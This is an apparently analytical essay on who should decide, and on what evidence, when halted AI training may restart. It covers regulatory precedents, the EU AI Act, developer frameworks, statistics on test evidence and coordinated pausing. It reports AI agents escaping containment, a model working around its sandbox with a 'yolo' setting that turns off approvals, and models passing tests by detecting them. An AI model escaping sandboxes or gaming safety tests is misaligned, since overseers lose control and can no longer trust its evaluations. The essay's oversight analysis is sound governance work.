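In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible between mammals through the air. It asked researchers already doing such work to pause voluntarily. Funding agencies could make exceptions for research urgently needed for public health or national security, and 10 of the 21 affected projects went ahead on that basis.

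The government announced that the pause would last until it had adopted a new policy, but did not specify what evidence would make the research acceptable. An advisory board delivered recommendations in May 2016, the White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the health department published its review framework on 19 December 2017. The National Institutes of Health lifted the pause the same day. Under the framework, a group of officials from across the department reviewed the riskiest proposals before funding. They considered whether the laboratory could do the work safely, whether the benefits justified the risks, and whether a safer method could answer the same question.

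The pause therefore ended without a finding that any particular experiment was safe. Replacing a blanket halt with case-by-case review is reasonable, but researchers had waited 38 months without knowing what evidence to collect. In May 2025 an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, at least until officials completed another policy.

### What carries over to AI training

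An authority can order a halt before it knows what conditions should end the halt, because an emergency order can't wait for a complete diagnosis. But it should have to publish exit criteria soon afterwards. The Davis-Besse panel took five months to publish its criteria, which would be far too slow for a training run. A law could give the authority two weeks to issue a provisional checklist and let it add items only with a written reason.

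An AI regulator could adopt the FDA's procedure almost unchanged. It could identify the models and activities it had stopped, define a complete response as a safety case with test results, and answer by a fixed date. It could also use partial holds to keep a model offline while allowing containment tests, much as the FAA allowed test flights without passengers.

A regulator should also look beyond the fault that caused the halt. Inspectors at Davis-Besse and in the MAX review found problems that repairing the original fault would not have fixed. A broader inspection would probably also have found problems remaining after OpenAI's first repair in July 2026, when it rebuilt one compromised service and resumed testing, and its agents then found another way out.

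Finally, a regulator can attach conditions that last after the restart. For a large RL run, it might require a report at every checkpoint and an inspection halfway through. It could then approve the restart on less evidence than it would need for a restart without conditions, provided it could stop the run again quickly.

### What does not carry over

All three safety regulators had authority over the activity before anything went wrong. A nuclear plant needs a licence, an aircraft needs a certificate, and a drug trial needs an application that the FDA has allowed to proceed. Each regulator could therefore halt the work by suspending that permission. AI developers generally need no permit to train a model, so a restart law would first have to create a permit requirement, or at least a power to prohibit specific runs. The gain-of-function precedent doesn't avoid this problem, because it depended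 on public grants and AI developers mostly use private money.

The authorities also had staff. The FAA (2020) reported that more than 40 people worked full time on its MAX review and that the agency spent over 60,000 hours on it. To do that much work in 30 days, an AI regulator would need about 350 people working 40 hours a week. At the same weekly rate, METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring, which took two researchers three weeks, required roughly 240 hours. Reviewing an AI restart may take much less work than reviewing an aircraft redesign, but an authority with a few dozen specialists could not copy the FAA's process at the speed developers want.

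These regulators could also draw on past failures. The NRC could compare the damage at Davis-Besse with earlier cases of boric acid corrosion. The FAA had flight recorder data from two crashes and decades of experience with earlier 737s. AI developers have only a handful of serious incidents to compare, mostly from 2026, and their models differ in capabilities. An AI regulator would have to rely more on judgement, so its refusals would be harder to defend in court.

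Once the FAA had approved the new software for the Boeing 737 MAX, every aircraft could run the same version. The biggest difference with AI is that the model changes throughout the run the regulator has approved, and the environment around it may change every day. A drug trial is a closer comparison in one respect, because the FDA allows a company to follow a plan for studying a drug whose effects nobody yet knows, and the company must tell the agency when the plan changes. Permission for AI should cover only the setting stated in the safety case and should lapse if the developer goes beyond that setting.

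A prohibited training run is also harder to detect than a grounded aircraft taking off, because from outside it looks like any other work in a data centre. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors stationed at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. An AI regulator would need something similar, such as staff with access to records of computing use. Otherwise, a developer could restart under another project's name.

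### What the European Commission can do

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, and its enforcement powers over them have applied since 2 August 2026. The developer does not have to ask the Commission before restarting anything. Instead, the Commission can intervene under Article 93, which lets it request that a developer:

- comply with its duties under the Act;
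- take measures to reduce a risk, if the Commission's evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Despite the mild word "request," the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also demand information and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, so it could examine the evidence for a restart.

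It is less clear whether these powers cover training. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Yet Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from a model's development. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main initial training run, which favours the view that the powers cover training. The two provisions fit together best if the duties begin once a developer has placed a model on the EU market, and then cover later training of that model. This is an interpretation, and a developer facing a large fine would probably contest it.

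On this reading, the Commission's influence depends on which model the developer has halted. It is strongest when the developer wants to resume training a model that it already sells in Europe. For an unreleased successor, the Commission could ask about the risks and later restrict sales, but it would struggle to prevent the training itself. It has the least influence over a model that the developer never intends to sell, such as the research prototype that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack.

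Article 93 also has no equivalent of the clinical hold's exit procedure. The developer has a right to reasons and normally to a hearing, but the article sets no deadline for the Commission to reconsider a restriction once the developer has fixed the problem. The Commission could partly address this by making a developer's commitments binding, which Article 93 allows when the developer offers during talks to reduce a risk. Those commitments could state what the developer must show before it makes the model available again. The EU Code of Practice, which many developers have signed, asks them to proceed only if they themselves judge the risks acceptable.

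### The United States, the UK and China

No authority in these countries appears to have a general power in late 2026 to approve or refuse the restart of AI training.

| Jurisdiction | Must an authority approve a training restart? | Nearest existing power |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | No | Courts can order a company to stop unlawful conduct; testing by federal experts is voluntary |
| California | No | The state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework |
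| New York | No | Reporting duties and state oversight, from January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | No | The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement |
| China | No, for training that does not serve the public | Security assessment and registration of many public services, and orders to suspend a service |

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act comes closest to regulating restarts in the United States. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If a developer's framework prohibited a restart until certain safeguards had passed their tests, and the developer restarted anyway, the attorney general could seek a penalty.

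However, the developer writes the framework and can change it. OpenAI's halt clause is in its *Preparedness Framework*, not in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the Act, so it is doubtful whether California could enforce the clause. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small compared with the cost of delaying a major training run.

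State audit laws and the voluntary White House accord could produce more evidence about a restart, but neither requires a developer to get a regulator's permission. A court might restrict a restart, for example as part of a judgment or settlement after a model had broken into someone's systems. The restriction would bind only that company and would come after lengthy proceedings, and the judge would have to work out the technical conditions with the parties.

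China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exclude research and development that has not reached that stage. A company might therefore need official clearance to bring a suspended chatbot back online but not to resume training the model behind it. This is the same boundary as in Europe, though Chinese officials have more control over the release.

### Would a regulator judge better than the developer?

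The MAX also illustrates the risk of relying on a regulator. The FAA had let Boeing employees carry out some of the original certification work on its behalf, a form of regulatory capture in which an authority comes to depend on the industry it oversees. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020) cites a report finding that schedule, cost and production pressures at Boeing had further compromised safety.

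For the return to service, the FAA delegated none of these findings to Boeing. This was an important correction, but Boeing still supplied most of the test data. The FAA conducted about 50 hours of flight and simulator tests and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's. The other authorities reviewed the same Boeing data, so their approvals did not each rest on independent evidence. EASA's own simulator work mattered because it didn't depend entirely on Boeing's data. An AI regulator should likewise run some of its own attacks on a training environment, even if it can't repeat every test.

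Some dependence on the company is hard to avoid. A government committee that examined the original MAX certification defended delegating certification work to company employees as an effective use of the FAA's resources, but recommended more protection for those employees. Frontier AI developers know far more about their models than any agency does, and an agency that refused their help would probably make worse decisions. A regulator can accept their help and still have its own staff make the final findings, publish its reasons and bar officials from moving straight into jobs at companies whose restarts they approved.

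Delay is the stronger objection. The Davis-Besse halt lasted almost two years and the US grounding of the MAX lasted 20 months, whereas OpenAI's September halt lasted 11 days. An AI model might no longer be worth training after a 20-month halt. Much of the time in the two older cases went into physical repairs, redesign and retraining, which would have taken a long time no matter who decided on the restart. But officials' tendency to wait too long can add to the delay. A response deadline, partial approvals and written reasons for refusal would reduce this bias.

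Governments have limited expertise, but the UK and US testing institutes have found faults in OpenAI's safeguards that the company had missed. These institutes can't stop a restart. The Commission has legal powers, but it exercises them mainly over the market. A country that wanted a restart permit could have its testing institute examine the evidence and a separate authority decide. This would require legislation and more staff. It would also end the informal cooperation in which companies show testers their weaknesses without fear of being refused a permit.

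Despite these problems, a competent regulator has less reason than the developer to allow a restart too early, because it does not lose revenue while the model is stopped. The developer can't reproduce this advantage internally. The case for requiring the regulator's permission is strongest for large runs at a halt threshold, where a mistake could cause severe harm outside the company. It is weaker for small offline tests, where waiting for a permit could delay evidence the regulator needs.

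Requiring a permit before the regulator has enough staff could make matters worse. Officials who couldn't assess the evidence would either refuse every request or approve whatever the developer submitted, giving it the government's endorsement. A new regulator could begin with a narrower power to reject any restart request that lacks a safety case, test results or an outside review. Checking that these are included takes far less expertise than deciding whether a frontier model is safe to train.

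## Choosing who decides and how much evidence is enough

As of late 2026, none of the main AI-producing countries requires a regulator to approve a training restart, so the developer chooses who decides and how strong the evidence has to be. These choices affect each other, because a decider who would bear little of the harm from a mistake has less reason to insist on strong evidence.

### Who recommends, decides and overrules

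An appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out who decides. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. The chief executive or delegate can also decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports.

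The advisory group depends on the OpenAI leaders it advises, who appoint its members and chair and decide whether to reappoint members when their one-year terms end. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and so could overrule several worried members. Short terms bring in fresh views, but a member whose term is about to end may hesitate to oppose a restart because the leaders control reappointment.

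The group also relies on other staff for its evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which tested models for severe risks. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement capabilities all reported to its head of safety. Either way, the people who produce the evidence work for the executives who decide what to do with it.

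The board committee is outside that chain of command. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) established it as an independent committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, that oversees development as well as deployment. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the committee can require safety measures up to and including halting a model's release. Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman that the committee had used its authority to delay releases.

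The committee therefore has real power, but the known examples all concern releases. The committee usually knows a release date in advance, whereas a team could restart a halted run at any time. The framework promises the committee "visibility into processes" but sets no deadline for reporting decisions to it, and a short run might finish before the committee meets. A restart rule could require three working days' notice to the committee before any large run resumes.

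OpenAI's post of 18 November 2026 is looser still. It doesn't identify who makes the company's determinations, which "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. The "may" seems to apply to both bodies, so on a literal reading OpenAI need not involve either. A team could restart a training run without consulting them and not contradict the post, though OpenAI may have meant only to describe its practice, and the framework's firmer duty still covers deployments. OpenAI could make review mandatory for halted work by replacing "may be reviewed" with "must be reviewed before work resumes".

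The October restart shows how little outsiders learn about these decisions. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), a Brazilian news report, notes that OpenAI itself judged its protections good enough. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly who made that judgement or whether the advisory group agreed.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy required both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, to approve the release of a model that needed stronger safeguards. Anthropic then notified its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and select some of its directors. The officer could block a release that the chief executive wanted, unless the company replaced the officer. The trust had no vote on individual releases and could influence them only through the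 board. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the earlier version is an example of how a developer can divide a decision, not evidence of who approved Anthropic's restarts in the summer of 2026.

### Comparing the possible deciders

| Decider | Main strength | Main weakness | Decisions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Can act within hours and is personally accountable | Feels the cost of every day's delay | Small steps that the company can reverse |
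| Internal safety group | Understands the evidence best | Works for the people it may have to refuse | Recommending a restart, ordering a stop |
| Board committee | Can overrule the chief executive | Meets seldom and relies on staff for information | Large runs |
| Body with a veto | Can prevent a restart that everyone else wants | May block safe work for too long | Runs at a halt threshold |
| Several developers jointly | No member gains by restarting alone | May break competition law, and members may vote to hold back a rival | Dangers that several developers' models share |
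| Wider public | Would suffer most of the harm from a disaster | Slow, and poorly placed to judge technical evidence | Whether anyone should build a type of system at all |

Some developers already let internal bodies or leaders block a release or training run. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework requires a company governance body to approve a safety case before the general release of certain high-risk models. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines let any of several senior leaders veto an RL run.

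Giving each leader a veto makes it less likely that they approve an unsafe run, but more likely that they block a safe one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three leaders would wrongly approve an unsafe run 40 percent of the time and wrongly refuse a safe one 10 percent of the time. If each has a veto and they judge independently, they approve an unsafe run only 6 percent of the time, but block a safe one 27 percent of the time. If they vote by majority, they approve an unsafe run 35 percent of the time and block a safe one 3 percent of the time. The veto is better when a wrong restart would do far more harm than a delay. However, leaders who read the same report and answer to the same chief executive will tend to make the same mistakes, so three vetoes inside one company protect less than three independent ones.

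Many more people should be able to stop work than to restart it. In the September incident, a person began reviewing the alert within 18 minutes of the breach, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Exame. OpenAI's investigation found that an expected automatic stop had not happened, which caused confusion. A rule letting the person on duty stop any run, without first checking whether a machine or a manager has already done so, would have shortened that delay. The same person should not be able to restart the run alone, because restarting requires judging what caused the alert and what else might go wrong.

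### Why the bar for restarting may be higher

If a developer uses the same risk limit for halting and restarting, it could halt and restart repeatedly when a model's measured risk is close to that limit, because measurements vary even when the model doesn't change. A thermostat avoids this problem by using two thresholds. It might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that tiny changes in temperature don't switch the heating on and off all day.

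Suppose a developer halts work on a model if it tries to bypass a safeguard more than 10 times per 1,000 test tasks. The developer repeats the test every week in a sealed environment, and the result typically differs from the true rate by about 1. If the true rate is exactly 10, about half the weekly results will be above the limit. If the same limit governed both stopping and restarting, work would stop or restart about every second week, even though the model had not changed.

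If the developer instead requires a result below 8 before restarting, random variation alone will produce one only about 2 percent of the time. A repair that lowers the true rate to 6 will meet that requirement almost every week. The gap between the two thresholds therefore makes it unlikely that noise will end the halt, and it rarely delays a restart after a real improvement.

The gap also delays some restarts. If the repair lowers the true rate to 9, the rate is below the level that would have stopped the model, but the developer will wait six weeks on average for a result below 8. The developer can narrow the gap by measuring more precisely. Using four times as many independent tasks would halve the typical error, and a restart bar of 9 would then give the same protection against noise as 8 did before.

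According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's August 2026 announcement set different standards of evidence for pausing work and for going ahead with it. An alert that staff could not quickly dismiss was enough to pause an activity, but the largest planned run had to wait for positive evidence of alignment.

Strict restart criteria could discourage people from stopping work. An engineer who knows that stopping a run will delay colleagues by three weeks may wait for more certainty before doing it. The developer can reduce this reluctance by treating a brief pause differently from a halt. If the team on duty shows that the alert that prompted a pause was false, the run resumes at once. The strict criteria apply only if the team confirms the alert or can't explain it.

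### What a passed test is worth

The number of passes a developer should require depends on how often unsafe systems pass. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system has a 5 percent chance of being unsafe, and that a test passes 95 percent of safe systems and 30 percent of unsafe ones.

Of 10,000 such systems, 500 are unsafe and 9,500 are safe. The test passes 150 of the unsafe systems and 9,025 of the safe ones. A system that passes therefore has a 150 in 9,175 chance of being unsafe, or 1.6 percent. If a second, independent test has the same error rates, 45 unsafe and about 8,574 safe systems pass both, which lowers the chance to 0.5 percent.

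The calculation is shorter with odds, which are the chance that the system is unsafe divided by the chance that it is safe. Each pass multiplies the odds by 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32, and each failure multiplies them by 0.70/0.05, or 14.

| Results | Chance that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|
| No test yet | 5% |
| One pass | 1.6% |
| Two passes | 0.5% |
| One failure | 42% |
| One failure, then one pass | 19% |
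| One failure, then two passes | 6.8% |
| One failure, then three passes | 2.3% |

One failed test raises the chance that the system is unsafe from 5 to 42 percent, and it takes three passes to bring that chance back below 5 percent. After a single pass, the system is still almost four times as likely to be unsafe as it seemed before any testing. Even without random switching, the developer therefore has a reason to require more evidence for a restart than for a halt.

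After a real repair, the old failure is less informative about the current system. How much less depends on the evidence that the repair worked, so the developer can't simply return to the original 5 percent. It should record its starting estimate and the reasons for it before running the new tests.

The second pass helps this much only if it is independent of the first. If unsafe systems pass because they detect the test, the same systems will pass again, and the chance will stay at roughly 1.6 percent however often the developer repeats the test. Similarly, OpenAI would have learned little from replaying the same few past failures of its long-horizon model. New failures from other environments would have been closer to an independent test.

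### Why every attempt belongs in the log

A developer can retest an unsafe system after it fails. If the system is unchanged and has an independent 70 percent chance of failing each attempt, it has an 83 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.7^5).

A safe system almost always passes at least once in five attempts. If a developer reports only that its system passed, and may have made up to five attempts, the chance that the system is unsafe falls from 5 percent to 4.2 percent. A reported pass on a single attempt would have lowered it to 1.6 percent.

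But if a complete log shows that the system failed four times and then passed, the chance that it is unsafe is above 99 percent on these assumptions. That figure is too extreme for practical use, since real attempts are rarely independent and a fault in the test could also cause repeated failures. Still, it shows that the final pass is almost no evidence of safety unless the developer can explain the earlier failures.

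A restart rule should therefore require the developer to log every attempt, including the ones it abandons. Otherwise, a team could cancel a test that is going badly and call it a rehearsal. Each entry should contain the date, the versions of the system and the test, the result and any change since the last attempt. Someone outside the team seeking the restart should keep the log, and no one should be able to edit it afterwards, as with the records of agents' actions under OpenAI's September guidelines.

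Engineers need to run rough tests while they make repairs. They can log these as development tests and keep an unused test for the restart decision. If the system fails that test, they should have to change the system or find a fault in the test before trying again.

### Setting the bar by the harm at stake

Whether a 1.6 percent chance is low enough depends on how the harm from restarting an unsafe system, *H*, compares with the harm from keeping a safe one stopped for longer, *C*. If *p* is the chance that the system is unsafe, the expected harm is *pH* from restarting and (1 − *p*)*C* from waiting. Restarting has the lower expected harm when *p* is less than *C*/(*C* + *H*).

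The next table uses a waiting cost of $20 million, the same test and the same starting chance of 5 percent. All the passes are independent, with no failures.

| Harm from a wrong restart | Highest acceptable chance that the system is unsafe | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2% | 1 |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | 3 |
| $100 billion | 0.02% | 5 |

A better test can replace several weak ones. If a test passed only 3 percent of unsafe systems and 95 percent of safe ones, one pass would be about as strong evidence of safety as three passes of the original test. It would also delay fewer safe restarts, because a safe system would fail it 5 percent of the time but would fail at least one of three original tests 14 percent of the time.

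The same formula shows why it matters who decides. Suppose a wrong restart would cause $10 billion of harm, but the developer would pay only $1 billion of it through lost business and legal claims. A developer that counts only its own losses needs one pass, while a decider that counts everyone's losses needs three. They can disagree even if both are honest and read the evidence correctly. A board committee with a duty to the public, or an outside body with a veto, is valuable partly because it can count the harm the company would not pay for.

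This method works best for harms that people can reasonably express in money. For a run that might kill thousands of people, a decider may instead want a fixed limit on the probability, whatever the cost of waiting. The decider would still calculate how many passes are needed to meet that limit in the same way.

### Coordinated pausing

A halt by one developer does little about a danger that its rivals' models share. Alaga and Schuett therefore propose a scheme, published in September 2023, in which one model's failure halts work at several companies. It has five steps:

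1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

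The scheme has four versions. Alaga and Schuett think the one in which a shared auditor permits the restart comes close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. They eventually want a legal requirement, with a regulator deciding based on an auditor's recommendation.

The proposal leaves the restart threshold largely undefined. It expects whoever decides to need discretion and to weigh technical, social and organisational factors case by case. It calls for more research on how well a developer must understand a capability before resuming work, and on which precautions are adequate. This is reasonable for an early proposal, but a developer applying it would have to define most of the threshold itself.

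Alaga and Schuett also set no cut-off for when two models are "similar", though they suggest comparing architecture, size, training data or computing power. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, their scheme might have required Anthropic and Google DeepMind to stop work on comparable models. The companies would probably have disagreed about who had to stop.

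Developers that halt because another developer's model failed also need their own condition for restarting. Alaga and Schuett expect them to want to resume before that developer does. A fair rule might let them resume once they show that their own models lack the dangerous capability or that their safeguards can handle it. Otherwise, a developer with a safe model would have to wait for a rival to fix an unsafe one, and the rival would have little reason to hurry.

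**Competition law.** Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. An agreement to stop development could break either law, and US courts may not accept public safety as a defence. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers make separate commitments, avoid sharing commercially sensitive information and let an auditor pass on news of a failure. A joint vote on restarting looks especially risky, because competitors would decide when one of them could resume development. Giving that decision to an auditor or regulator avoids much of the problem.

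**Enforcement.** A developer that breaks a contract may be able to pay the penalty and carry on. Larger penalties tied to revenue would make this less attractive, and cloud companies could reserve the right in their terms to withhold computing power during a halt. An enforcer also needs to know that the developer is running the model that passed. The two can differ, as the version of GPT-4 that auditors examined in 2023 differed from the one OpenAI released. One way to check is to compare hashes, which are short codes computed from a model's weights that change if the weights do.

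A leading developer might falsely report a danger to slow its competitors. Transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers would make a false report harder to hide. Companies may also resist having rivals check their work. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which scrutiny between companies was among the least popular proposals, although more experts supported it than opposed it.

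Developers can improve their methods on small models during a halt. When they regain access to large amounts of computing power, these improvements may together cause a sudden leap in capability. Tests of the halted model would then be a poor guide to the first model trained after the restart. To limit the leap, Alaga and Schuett propose restricting data and computing power during the halt and capping the capability gains allowed from safety work. A staged restart would also help, because the developer could detect a leap before the largest training run.

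Events in July 2026 resembled the voluntary version, since each company decided what to stop and when to restart without needing the other's agreement. Still, Anthropic's halt and review after the Hugging Face attack uncovered incidents at Anthropic itself, which supports the idea that one developer's failure should make others check their own work.

### Ending a halt by date or by consensus

Some proposals would end a halt without referring to any particular safeguard. In March 2023 *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In October 2025 the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific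 consensus that developers could build such AI safely and controllably.

A six-month pause for a group of companies should start only when the last of them stops. To show that the period had passed, each company would need to publish when it stopped, which models and how much computing power the halt covered, and records that an outsider could compare with its data centres' activity. These records would show only that time had passed, but the letter proposed that developers use the pause to write and adopt shared safety protocols. A better exit condition would therefore require both six months and finished protocols that independent experts had checked.

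OpenAI's summer halt combined a time limit with open-ended requirements. One pause lasted two weeks, but Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that OpenAI's Mia Glaese said staff could not proceed with their workloads for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements. If the requirements are adequate, they tie a restart more closely to the danger than a date does. A date is still useful for scheduling a review. A developer could promise to examine the evidence after 30 days, publish its decision and keep the work stopped unless the decider approves a restart.

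Scientific consensus is a more relevant test, but someone has to define it. An independent body could choose the experts in advance, limit the share who work for AI developers, and ask the experts about a written safety case for a specified system. The rule might require 90 percent agreement in two surveys a year apart, with the dissenters' reasons published. Requiring unanimity would be too strict because it would give every expert a veto.

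The question has to name a specific system because experts can agree on a principle and still disagree about every application of it. In the survey cited by Alaga and Schuett, 93 percent thought developers should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but respondents might have had very different levels of danger in mind. Agreement that superintelligence "can be built safely" would be just as hard to apply when deciding whether a particular company may start a particular run. The sample also matters, because a result of 75 percent from a random sample of 51 experts would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and people who choose to answer a survey on AI safety may not be typical.

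The same body could measure public support by polling representative samples in many countries, after explaining the main benefits and risks. A poll wouldn't authorise anyone to act, but a vote in a legislature or a referendum could, within one country. A worldwide ban would also need a rule for cases where the public supports development in one country and opposes it in another.

OpenAI has accepted a similar idea for fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build better successors without people directing the work. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that the company thinks nobody should pursue this until it is safe, and that whether to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". That phrase does not specify who would vote, on what question or how large a majority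 they would need.

Consensus suits decisions of this size, which a society might reasonably take years to make, but it is a poor way to decide whether to resume a small offline run after a configuration error. A few qualified people with a complete test log could reach a sound decision about that in days.

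## Keeping a halt from ending without a recorded decision

Even if a developer gives the restart decision to a committee, an auditor or a regulator, the halt can end without any of them deciding to end it. Engineers might bring back one workload after another, or managers might change the model's risk level or the policy, until the halt has no practical effect. Each step can look sensible to the person taking it, and nobody asks whether the developer has met the exit condition.

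The table separates what had happened by early December 2026 from what is only possible.

| Route | Sign an outsider could see | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Work returns piece by piece | Announcements name what has resumed but not what is still stopped | Happened at OpenAI in July and August 2026 |
| The developer reclassifies the model | A lower risk level, a new name, or a category that loses its halt threshold | No known case of a halt ending this way; OpenAI changed its categories in 2025 |
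| The developer defines "adequate" afterwards | The pass mark first appears together with the result | Possible for OpenAI's long-horizon model; the public record can't settle it |
| The developer amends its policy | The text at the restart differs from the text at the halt | Anthropic dropped a pledge before its 2026 halts; OpenAI announced a rewrite during one |
| The developer cites a rival's progress | The stated reasons concern competitors, not safeguards | Both companies adopted provisions for this; no known restart relied on one |
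| The developer discloses the restart late | A gap between the restart and its announcement | Happened at OpenAI, with gaps from 4 days to several weeks |

### Work that returns piece by piece

OpenAI's first restart of the summer came in early July, when cyber evaluations resumed after staff had rebuilt Artifactory, the compromised software service, as OpenAI later reported. The staff seem to have treated the problem as a broken service, so the models resumed running once the service was restored. A separate decision about the models would have required someone to first declare that they had stopped.

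After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI went through its workloads one at a time. This can be a good way to restart in stages, but if nobody considers the approvals together, the halt ends without anyone declaring it over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer accepts any workload with at most a 1 in 500 chance of a serious escape. With 150 independent workloads at that limit, the chance of at least one escape is 26 percent (1 − 0.998^150), even though each workload met the standard. The developer therefore needs a limit on the total risk, and someone who can refuse the next workload because of the ones already running.

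The last restrictions left in a halt are the easiest to lose track of. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs "temporarily". It does not appear to have announced whether or when those runs resumed.

### Reclassifying the model

A developer can properly lower a model's risk level when new evidence shows that the model is less dangerous than feared, but lowering it when only the definition of the level has changed avoids the exit condition.

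OpenAI's known rating changes in 2026 were increases. In November, according to CNA, it rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber. It released the new model to a small group of vetted customers the same day. The *Preparedness Framework* allows a release if the safeguards are sufficient, so this was not in itself a breach, but it means outsiders can't infer a halt from a Critical rating.

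A developer can also change which capabilities have a halt threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI split up the Model Autonomy category of its Preparedness Framework. Self-improvement became a category with its own halt threshold. Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction, became a "research category", which has no such threshold. OpenAI's reason was that its account of how this ability could lead to harm was not yet mature enough. OpenAI also moved persuasion risks out of the framework (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

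Nothing suggests that OpenAI made these changes to escape a halt, but they mattered a year later, when it paused its long-horizon model because the model had worked around a sandbox during long tasks. That behaviour is close to long-range autonomy, for which the framework had neither a halt threshold nor an exit condition, so OpenAI had to work out both itself.

### Defining "adequate" afterwards

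OpenAI restored access to the long-horizon model after judging that its new safeguards had missed only low-severity actions. In one case, the model started a second coding session to reach a project-tracking tool and used a setting called "yolo", which turns off approval requests and the sandbox. OpenAI noted that the model could have reached the tool without that setting.

OpenAI had paused this model for getting around its sandbox, so a reader might expect OpenAI to rate an unnecessary session without a sandbox as more serious. The rating may be right, because other barriers may have been in place. But OpenAI published the criterion and the result in the same post, so an outsider can't tell whether it set the criterion before it knew the result.

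### Amending the policy

OpenAI announced its revision of the *Preparedness Framework* ten days before the large run restarted. It had not published a revised text by the restart, so it did not end that halt by publishing an easier rule. But it had told readers that the written rule would change and had not said what would apply in the meantime.

OpenAI could amend its *Frontier Governance Framework* during a halt under the framework's own procedure. Executives, the head of the legal department and several safety and security leaders can propose amendments. The company presents material changes to a board committee "for oversight", which is a weaker requirement than committee approval. OpenAI then has its usual 30 days to publish them, which is also the deadline under California law.

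A thirty-day publication deadline is long compared with recent halts. A developer could halt on day 1, loosen its policy on day 5, restart on day 11 and publish the new text on day 35. It would have met the deadline, but outsiders would have spent more than three weeks judging the restart by the old policy.

### Anthropic's condition about its lead

Anthropic's February 2026 amendment made competition part of its rule for halting. The company dropped its old pledge and would no longer pause because it lacked adequate safeguards if it did not also have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

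This condition could end a halt as well as prevent one. Suppose Anthropic stops a run while it is ahead and a rival catches up six weeks later. The commitment to stay stopped would then no longer apply, even though the model would be just as dangerous and its safeguards no better. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether the condition is met, because Anthropic judges its own lead and the most capable models are often unreleased.

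Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. Developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training.

Critics answer that a pledge to stop is useful only when stopping would hurt the developer, and that the main harm is losing ground to competitors. An exception for competition therefore removes the pledge in the situation Anthropic wrote it for. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he also worried about danger growing gradually, without any single moment that sets off an alarm.

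The new rule works even less well if every developer adopts it. The leading company would halt only as long as its lead lasted, and the companies behind it would have no duty to halt. If all the companies were roughly level, none would have to halt.

Anthropic's argument is strongest for a long halt by one company whose rivals are less careful. It is much weaker for a halt of a week or two, which is unlikely to change who leads the industry. After dropping its old pledge, Anthropic still stopped its cyber evaluations and some of its training in the summer of 2026, but outsiders could no longer compare its restarts with that pledge.

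### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a narrower provision, under the heading "Marginal risk". It covers the case where another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires for that capability, but only if it:

- rigorously confirms that the rival has done this;
- judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
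- publicly acknowledges the change;
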